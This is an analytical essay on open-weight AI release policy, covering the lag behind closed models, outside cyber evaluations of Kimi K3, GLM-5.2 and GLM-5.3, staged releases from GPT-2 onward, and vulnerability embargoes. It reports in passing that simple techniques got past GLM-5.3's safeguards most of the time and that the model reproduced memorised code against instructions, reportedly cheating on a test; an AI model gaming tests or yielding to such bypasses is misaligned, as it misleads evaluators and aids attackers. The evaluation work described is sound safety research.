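| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 3 months (2 at release) |

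Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions or similar ones. All these figures exclude closed models that companies use internally but haven't released, so they measure only the lag behind closed models the public can use.

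A lag of only a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its four-month figure doesn't predict when open models will make the same jump.

### Less added risk and less time

A short lag between closed and open models reduces the marginal risk of one open release. If a closed model has offered the same ability for three months, a determined attacker may already have found a way to use it. How much the lag reduces the risk depends on the closed model's safeguards. If they work well, publishing an equivalent open model gives attackers an ability they didn't have, even if the lag is only a week.

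A short lag also leaves less time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses, before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If defenders start when the closed model comes out:

time exposed = time needed to fix the weakness − lag

A hospital that needs eight months to replace a vulnerable system is safe if the lag is ten months, but it is exposed for four months if the lag is only four. A short lag can therefore make a release more damaging, even though it makes the release look harmless.

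Publishing a fix for a software flaw can also reveal the flaw to attackers. The Firefox attacks by Ament and colleagues started from published fixes, which pointed the model to the flaws. Users remain exposed until they install the fix. Software makers can shorten this period by delivering updates faster, but many organisations take weeks or months to install them.

### Who has to prove what

Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and former head of public policy at Stability AI, makes a strong case in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that those who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof. He argues that risk depends on how confident people are in their estimates, as well as on the probability and size of the harm. Governments don't restrict speech, electricity or the web on the basis of speculation, so he thinks they should allow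 powerful open models by default. A restriction would need specific evidence of an unacceptable risk that can't be reduced by less burdensome measures, such as banks blocking suspicious payments or suppliers screening orders for dangerous materials.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. Brooks expects that if open models must always stay behind the frontier, everyone will depend on a few companies for the best AI, with no way to inspect or adapt it. By August 2025, developers had shared 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 from Meta's Llama. But he accepts that before a release, governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations and a documented decision, and have developers share the findings with government testers.

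A restriction in one country may not reduce the risk much. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that an American ban would leave Chinese models dominant, and that these may have weaker safeguards.

The reply to Brooks is that publication is irreversible. When confidence in an estimate is low, the true harm could be much smaller or much larger, and only a developer who has not yet released the weights can still decide whether to release them after learning which it is. If evidence of danger emerges only after release, as NTIA conceded it might, a rule that requires such evidence before restricting a release would not stop a dangerous one.

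In the 2026 debate over AI and hacking, the researcher Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, wrote in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He considered the open-weight GLM-5.3 about as capable, and little seemed to have changed in the month after its release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view, but he says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. He may turn out to be right, but nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 if he is wrong.

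Releasing any model's weights is irreversible, even if the model is harmless, so a ban based on irreversibility alone would rule out every release. Irreversibility is the strongest argument against release when a model would give the public a dangerous ability for the first time. When people have been able to download a similar model for months, it makes more sense to ask critics what risk another would add, as long as someone is tracking the combined risk from all released models.

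Closed models already in use can provide some of the missing evidence. If an open-weight model trails the frontier by five months, comparable closed models have been in use for five months, and their providers know what customers tried to do with them and how often the safeguards intervened. If providers shared those records, an assessor could learn something about likely misuse before the weights were public. An open-weight model at the frontier would have no such record, so its developer should have to provide stronger evidence of its own.

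Tse and colleagues similarly call for the most intensive testing and outside audits when an open-weight model exceeds the best closed ones, standard tests when it equals them, and lighter checks when it is well below them. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model can lag behind them and still be dangerous. GLM-5.3 was about half a year behind and could write working attacks on Firefox. An assessor should therefore also ask whether the new model can do something dangerous that no published model can.

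## Tests by governments and other outsiders

A developer that wants to publish a model has a commercial reason to conclude that the model adds little danger, so results from outside the company are more convincing. In the summer and autumn of 2026, outsiders tested the hacking ability of three Chinese open-weight models: Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. The main testers were the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Japan's AI Safety Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the security research company Irregular. Only one of their results was published before the tested model's weights were released.

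| Model | Weights public | Tester | Results public | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI | 17 July | 31 days after |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | CAISI | 17 September | 20 days after |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | Anthropic | 29 September | 32 days after |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | Irregular | By 29 October | About two months after |
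| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | 63 days after |

Testing after release was already the pattern. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, after the company had released it on 6 November.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, people could use the model but not download it, which gave outsiders up to eleven days to test it first. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on the seventh day.

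The institutes ran two main tests. One was ExploitBench, the set of 41 known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The other was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that UK AISI had used to compare GLM-5.2 with closed models. The model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest closed US models |
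|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Bugs turned into full code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench. Full code execution means the attacker can make the target run any code they like.

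The institutes' main conclusion was that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. The comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more for a decision about publishing weights, because GLM-5.2 was the best hacking model already available to download. Kimi K3 beat it on both tests. Kimi K3's one complete network attack matters too, because only four publicly released models had managed one in earlier testing, all of them closed. Kimi K3 was apparently about to become the first downloadable model to have done so.

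One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. An attacker who can keep trying would care more about the chance of at least one success than about the average step reached.

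But the simulated network was an easy target. It had no defenders or defensive software, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route for the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if somebody directed it and gave it initial access.

The institutes called these results preliminary. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They had to estimate Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. They also tested the American models with their filters switched off to measure the models' full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

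UK AISI had planned a fuller test of Kimi K3, using the same 70 short tasks as for GLM-5.2, "once its weights are publicly released" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The results would be directly comparable with those for other models, but they would come too late to inform the release.

Less than two days before the planned release, Hugging Face's download page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), still showed a countdown to 27 July. Moonshot published the full weights that day as scheduled, as Lv (2026) confirms in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

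### GLM-5.2

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had evaluated it by 25 June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI (2026) completed a much broader assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers. To check that the model was set up properly, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai’s published scores. It then tested the model’s abilities in mathematics, science, programming and hacking, as well as its safeguards and its resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads.

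CAISI combined the capability results by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. If one model is *d* points above another on the resulting scale, then:

odds of solving a task = weaker model's odds × 10^(*d*/400)

If a model has an even chance at some task, a model 400 points above it has a 91% chance. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Its hacking ability was similar to Claude Opus 4.6's (February 2026). CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

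The assessment also shows why outsiders need questions that the developer hasn't seen. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public programming benchmark, CAISI found it 12 points behind Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites programs in another language, it was 19 points behind Opus 4.8 and well below even Opus 4.6. The two tests measure different skills, so the larger gap doesn't prove that Z.ai had trained on public questions, but it does suggest that the company's comparison was too favorable.

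In safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build an exploit when the task had no malicious wording. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only misuse through prompts. It had the weights on its own servers but did not test a version with the refusals removed. This probably made little difference for exploit development, where the model already complied with requests, but it could matter a great deal for biology. CAISI's biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so it is weak evidence of how much an altered GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

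### GLM-5.3

Some outsiders worked with GLM-5.3 before its weights were released, during a two-week delay that Z.ai used for safety work. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security teams at Qi An Xin, Tencent and several other Chinese firms. In their trials with Z.ai, the model found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including operating systems such as Android and Windows.

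These numbers were public by mid-August, so there was strong evidence of the model's ability well before anyone could download it. But Z.ai was working with the testers, and a search for bugs mainly shows what the model can do for skilled defenders. It doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain from having the weights.

The independent assessments all came later. On 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI later estimated the gap at six to seven months, using a different set of tests.

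Anthropic followed with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 produced a complete, working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%), according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, a report in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 4.6 percentage points either way, so the test does not show which model is better.

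Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models. Its decision to restrict Mythos Preview looks wiser if a rival has given away similar ability without proper protection. The capability result is still fairly credible, because it is unflattering for Anthropic that a free model nearly matched one it had considered too dangerous for general release. The result also fits CAISI's estimate, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

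The comparison of safeguards calls for more caution, because Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's. Other testers support the finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak, but not the claim that Claude's were strong. The exact percentage also matters less for an open-weight model, since anyone can remove the refusals. 证券时报 reports that Z.ai had built three layers of protection and acknowledged at launch that only one, the model's own safety training, would still work after it published the weights.

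Irregular tested longer attacks by giving the released GLM-5.3 model 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the scenarios were not identical.

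Irregular also ran tests in which the model had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. GLM-5.3 used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version and notice what changed. Most real flaws are part of the original code, so this comparison wouldn't reveal them, and such a test can overstate a model's ability to find them. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the researchers told it not to.

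Memorization cannot explain every result, though, because Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser. They confirmed in an isolated environment that a chain of attacks worked.

### How the test setup changes the score

Japan's AI Safety Institute had the most trouble with its test. On 2 October, it reported that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had been available to download for five weeks. The institute then repeated the test with GLM-5.3, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

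At first, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute checked the logs and found that the model had submitted nothing to the scoring program on 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers changed three settings that controlled whether the model was in reasoning mode and whether it could see its earlier reasoning as it worked. With these settings, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37.

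| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, in the Kimi K3 assessment | 24% | – |

Excluding the failed first run, the testers' scores for GLM-5.3 are more than double those for GLM-5.2 and close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reported. The remaining differences arise at least partly because CAISI took the best of GLM-5.3's three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed one. A model with a 50% chance of reaching a step on each attempt has an 88% chance of reaching it at least once in three attempts.

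A failed run like this one would be harder to catch before release. The score of 3.8% looked suspicious because, by October, other people had reported that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking. Before the weights are public, an evaluator has little to compare a result with except the developer's own figures. A tester who accepted the first result could have cleared the strongest open-weight hacking model of its time. Checking the logs for unused tools and missing answers should therefore be routine.

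With the corrected settings, GLM-5.3 achieved full code execution on seven of the 41 tasks. The July assessment had found none for Kimi K3, but within about five weeks that reassuring result no longer held for open-weight models in general.

The Japanese institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from its scores. It tested the JavaScript engine without the protections that surround it in a real browser, and the model might have seen the known bugs and their fixes during training. It added that a low score doesn't prove a model lacks an ability.

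### What outside testers need

Testers first need access to the weights, so that they can retrain the model as an attacker might and run it privately. If the model runs on the developer's servers instead, the developer may be able to see the test questions. The team that tested Kimi K3 did its work before Moonshot published the weights. Testers of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 had all the access they needed, but the weights were already public.

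Because GLM-5.3's weights were open, government institutes, a security company and a direct competitor could all test it without Z.ai's permission and compare their results. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a restricted closed model. To get the same benefit before release, a developer would have to give its weights to several testers with secure facilities.

Governments can run some tests within weeks. UK AISI and CAISI published their limited assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch. CAISI took at most 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish the results. The Japanese institute's corrected run of GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks took about 74 hours of recorded running time and cost an estimated $679 in usage charges. Two weeks would therefore be enough for a few established tests if the setup worked the first time. A 30-day waiting period would allow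 something like CAISI's broader assessment of GLM-5.2, but it would leave little time to retrain the model and test the result, which none of the government assessments did.

The testers also need to agree on what to measure. Most of them used ExploitBench, but with different scoring rules. The published assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 dealt almost entirely with hacking. Irregular's work on broken instructions has some bearing on loss of control, but none of the evaluators reported how much either model could help with biological weapons or mass manipulation. CAISI's biology questions for GLM-5.2 tested only whether the model would answer.

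Finally, somebody has to be able to postpone the release if the results are bad, and none of these evaluators could. In July, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) noted that recently introduced approval windows for new AI models were still voluntary. A voluntary window can work if the developer cooperates, but developers can ignore it, and a Chinese company may have little reason to join a Western scheme.

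The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act on 2 August, between the releases of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. But a high hacking score alone would not justify an emergency order, because it is evidence of danger, not of a breach of the Act.

### Whether the results changed anything

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on the date it had announced, and there is no sign that the joint assessment affected the release. Moonshot may have read the results and decided they were acceptable. That would have been defensible, since the model was well behind the leading closed models and could not fully exploit any of the 41 bugs. A more cautious reader could have cited the complete network attack and asked for a delay. The institutes reported their measurements and made no recommendation about the release.

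Even a recommendation would have been hard to justify without a standard set beforehand. Nobody had publicly agreed how many complete attacks in ten attempts would be too many for an open-weight model, or how large an improvement over GLM-5.2 would call for more testing. Without such a standard, the institutes and Moonshot would probably have spent the four days arguing about what the result meant, when they might otherwise have had enough time to act on it.

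The gpt-oss review in 2025 had more effect because it improved OpenAI's tests before the weights were public. A test after release can still influence the developer's next model. In July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop exploits. Four weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with several new protections, including training to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. Z.ai may have been responding to CAISI or may have already planned the changes. But the published version of GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, so the weakness CAISI had found in GLM-5.2 remained.

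Late results are more useful to defenders. Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes that companies combine test results with ordinary information about software flaws to decide what to fix first, though it has not tested whether this improves companies' decisions. If a model can exploit a certain kind of bug, a company that uses the affected software can check whether it has installed the fix and whether outsiders can reach the system. Defenders would gain more if they received the results, or the model itself, some weeks before attackers could download the weights.

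## Staged release in practice

Outsiders would have more time to test a model if its developer released it in steps. In a staged release, the developer gives limited access, studies what happens and then decides whether to go further. OpenAI did this over nine months with GPT-2 in 2019. Z.ai did something similar over two weeks with GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

### By size or by user

A developer that stages by size publishes the smallest version of a model first. People study how it could be misused and work on defences, and the developer uses what they learn to predict the effects of the next size up. This works only if the larger model is a modest improvement on the smaller one. That was roughly true of GPT-2 but is less true today, because post-training can double a model's exploitation score without changing its size. Developers also often train the largest model first and use it to train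 the smaller ones.

Staging by user means starting with a small group, such as security partners, then admitting paying customers, and finally publishing the weights. The developer can revoke early users' access only if they use the model on its own servers and don't receive the weights.

Different groups also teach the developer different things. Security partners show what a model can do in skilled hands. Ordinary customers show what people ask for and how often the safeguards fail. A small group of vetted partners reveals very little about misuse, because the vetting is meant to keep misusers out and because serious misuse is rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 attempts something seriously harmful, and the developer notices every attempt:

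chance of seeing at least one attempt among *n* users = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

If one user in 10,000 would misuse a model, a trial with 100 users has a 1% chance of including at least one such user. The chance rises to 9.5% with 1,000 users and 95% with 30,000. A trial with 100 partners that finds no misuse is therefore almost no evidence that misuse will be rare.

Publishing the weights doesn't give everyone equal use of them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible, which also depends on hardware, technical skill and how useful the model is for a given purpose. It estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least $200,000 worth of chips. Access then widens in stages that the developer doesn't control, as other people compress the model, host it or build a simple interface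 for it.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the largest to produce fake news, spam and abuse.

| Date in 2019 | Weights published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Described the largest model and showed samples of its writing |
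| May | 355 million | Offered the two larger models to research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a report on its first six months of findings |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for the model's text |

In May, OpenAI listed what it had considered before taking the second step, including how easily people could generate coherent text with the model, how much human help this took, how soon others might replicate the model, and what uses had already appeared. These were sensible questions, but OpenAI did not set thresholds that would stop the next release.

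Between stages, OpenAI's staff searched public forums for signs of misuse. They found people discussing misuse but no direct cases of it, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. Four university groups studied the largest model before its release, under a legal agreement. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions on a 10-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last doubling in size added little credibility, which made the final release easier to justify.

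Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and found that it could write propaganda for each. Groups at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Oregon studied how fine-tuning affects detection of the model's text and how biased that text was.

Detection got harder as the model grew. A simple detector based on word frequencies was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model but only 74% of the time on text from the largest. OpenAI then trained a much better detector, which was right about 95% of the time. It warned that this was still too low for the detector to work alone. Suppose one post in 1,000 comes from GPT-2, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text:

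share of flagged posts that GPT-2 wrote = (0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.9%

A website that deleted every flagged post would delete about 53 human posts for each one by the model.

On 22 August, two days after the third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version of the largest model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that withholding a model gave little protection when others could rebuild it so easily. OpenAI published the original 75 days later, when withholding it would have achieved very little, and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

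GPT-2 is still the best example of a staged release that produced public knowledge. OpenAI had no deadline, and outsiders had months to study the same model that OpenAI was deciding whether to publish. The finding about misuse is the weakest, because serious propagandists don't discuss their plans in public forums and GPT-2 may have written too badly to interest them. Few groups could train such a model in 2019, so OpenAI could take nine months. A developer that waited that long now would probably see rivals publish something better in the meantime.

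### LLaMA: a week of restricted access

Meta staged the release of LLaMA by limiting who could get the weights. On 24 February 2023, it announced four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered all of them to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. Meta reviewed applications case by case and sent the weights to the people it approved.

On 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford showed that they could turn that version into a capable assistant for less than $600. Meta asked websites to remove copies and continued to approve researchers, but people could now get the model without its approval.

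Meta later reported more than 100,000 requests for access. If it had approved only 1,000 people, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would have been 63%. OpenAI's arrangement with four university groups was far safer and has no known leaks. But even a small commercial trial can fail. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of an unpublished Mistral model.

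Meta learned almost nothing about misuse in that week, because approved researchers had barely begun their work. But the leak showed that requiring applications does not prevent weights from spreading for long once many people have them. A developer that wants the option of stopping after an early stage should keep the weights on its own servers during that stage.

### gpt-oss: a postponement without stages

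OpenAI postponed its 2025 open-weight model twice. In June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the first delay to an unexpected research result. On 11 July, he announced another delay for safety tests and said that OpenAI didn't know how long they would take. On 5 August, the company released both sizes of gpt-oss to the public at the same time.

Those 25 days fell between full secrecy and full publication. They gave OpenAI time to finish retraining the model as an attacker might, and to act on criticism of its methods. But private testing covers only what the testers think to check. A trial with ordinary users might have revealed unexpected uses, as such trials often do with closed models.

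Leaving the date open was the right decision because OpenAI could have postponed the release again without breaking a promise if the tests had gone badly.

### GLM-5.3: who got in first

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A 2026 ChinaTechNews article on how Z.ai compared the model with Anthropic's Mythos 5 quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

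According to DoNews' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai opened the model on launch day to every subscriber of its coding service, and several other coding platforms offered early access. Z.ai's subscriptions started at $18 a month. The company restricted only the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions, which went first to selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme, KrASIA reports. A copy of the application form on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, invites organisations working in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology, so a great many could apply.

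Z.ai usually offers a model as a service before it publishes the weights. Dataconomy reports that paying subscribers got GLM-5.2 on 13 June, three days before its weights came out. The safety delay therefore added about eleven days to the company's previous schedule.

Z.ai announced the release of the weights on 28 August, ending the delay exactly two weeks after the launch. IT Home's *GLM-5.3*, from 29 August, also reports that the announcement came the previous evening. noze's *GLM-5.3* article on the licence gives 25 August, but it may have used the date when Z.ai created the download page, which can be earlier than the date when the page opens to the public.

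A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, came out in the same week. Z.ai had already given it a kind of public trial by offering it anonymously on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. The smallest model in a family may reach the most people, so a developer that releases its smaller models first shouldn't treat that release as a small experiment.

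### What the hardening changed

DoNews reports that Z.ai wanted to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence. This was ambitious for two weeks of work, since the refusal training was the only one of Z.ai's protections that would be built into the released weights.

Z.ai's benchmark scores give no evidence that the published weights were less capable of attack than the model was at launch. The *GLM-5.3* model card that accompanies the weights gives the same ExploitBench and ExploitGym scores that Z.ai reported at launch. Either Z.ai didn't repeat the tests after hardening the model, or the hardening made no difference to the scores. Outside testers later got similar ExploitBench scores using the published weights, so the hardening probably made no difference, whether or not Z.ai repeated the tests.

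The hardening may still have made the model refuse more openly malicious requests. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *More refusals than 5.2*, one user complained that the model refused in the same language as Claude, and suspected that Z.ai had trained it on Claude's answers. Another user, on the same *GLM-5.3* page, called it "Safety Maxxed to oblivion". These complaints are weak evidence of what changed during the two weeks, because Z.ai could have trained those refusals into the model before the launch. Irregular's test is stronger evidence, and the published model refused none of its attack scenarios.

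Z.ai's statement on the release mentions two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation. Neither the statement nor the model card gives the tests, the results or the level of risk that would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private. Cornelißen concludes in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved, but he considers it notable that a company known for releasing quickly postponed a model over its hacking ability at all.

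Even the details of Z.ai's benchmarks came out only with the weights. For example, Z.ai adjusted the two-hour limit on ExploitGym for the speed at which each model produces text, so that faster models would not have an advantage. This choice is defensible, but outsiders needed to know about it during the two weeks to question the results in time.

Some objected anyway. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman was not a neutral critic, because OpenAI sells competing closed models and its own test agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. The article also cites the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 as a sign that the alarm might be exaggerated. That test could not settle the question,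 because GLM-5.3 was much better at exploitation than Kimi K3.

### Thousands of flaws and two weeks to fix them

On launch day, Z.ai opened a public register of software flaws that security teams had found with its models. The register withholds the details of a flaw until its finder discloses it, normally after the software's maintainers have had time to fix it. This waiting period is called an embargo. noze read the register on 18 August and gives these totals in *GLM-5.3*:

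| Entry in the register | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws found | 2,436 |
| Rated critical or high | 1,097 |
| Already disclosed | 53 |
| Still under embargo | 2,383 |
| Software projects affected | 269 |

Clouditera Security, a Chinese company, had submitted 1,364 of the flaws, or 56%, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University 325. Axios reports flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), one was in code written 40 years earlier.

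Only 2.2% of the flaws were public on 18 August. The weights came out ten days later, so the finders and maintainers would have had to disclose about 238 flaws a day to make the rest public before then. They very likely did not, although maintainers may have fixed some flaws without disclosing them.

Two weeks is short by the security profession's own deadlines. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a mailing list for open-source security, Dahlman (2026) cites a maximum embargo of 14 days for flaws reported to that list, but this limit is for a final round of preparation, often after the maintainers already know about the problem. In the same discussion, Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects, describes a maximum of 90 days, with procedures "bursting at the seams" from the number of reports. If Z.ai's partners had reported every flaw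 on 14 August, a 90-day embargo would have lasted until 12 November, 76 days after the weights came out.

There is a good argument that longer embargoes wouldn't have helped much. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with a language model, which would make secrecy pointless. Lang (2026) of Red Hat reported duplicate findings that support this view, and Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle listed other maintainers who seemed to agree, including some from the Linux kernel.

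If they are right, the embargo protects users only while few people have a model that can find the same flaws. Publishing GLM-5.3's weights gave that ability to anyone with suitable hardware while most known flaws were still under embargo. Some of the exposure predated that release, because Axios credits the findings to Z.ai's GLM models in general, and GLM-5.2 had been free to download since June. Most attackers also lack the skill and time to repeat the work of several professional teams. But an attacker needs only one useful flaw, and Z.ai's partners had found more than a thousand serious ones.

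Faster disclosure is also risky, because attackers can use GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes into attacks on software that users have not yet updated. The safest order is for maintainers to prepare the fix, users to install it quickly, and the developer to release the weights afterwards. Z.ai's timetable allowed this in only a small share of cases.

Z.ai offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers, which gives small teams access to a tool they might not have the hardware to run. These scans are useful before and after release, but they are limited by the time people need to check the results. In an earlier experiment that noze describes, AI agents produced 759 program crashes, which human experts narrowed down to nine previously unknown flaws.

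### A licence condition for the largest hosts

The GLM-5.3 licence lets people use, alter, share and sell the model, with one added condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially if it meets two criteria:

- It sells access to models in a way that gives customers real control over the inputs, settings or training data.
- It and its affiliates have had more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 consecutive months.

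Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The condition doesn't apply to companies that build the model into a particular product or only pass requests on to another host.

As a safety measure, the condition targets the wrong companies. The largest cloud providers already have security staff, customer records and a reputation to protect. Neither a small host with no filters and anonymous customers nor a criminal group with rented chips needs a review. The condition may be more useful commercially, since it gives Z.ai influence over its largest potential competitors in selling access to GLM-5.3. Like the user limit in Meta's Llama licences, it could also make the model ineligible for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions.

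### Project Glasswing: a head start without a date

Baptista and Chen note that Z.ai's talk of launch partners and a "responsible process" echoed Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software. It never planned to publish the weights. In June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

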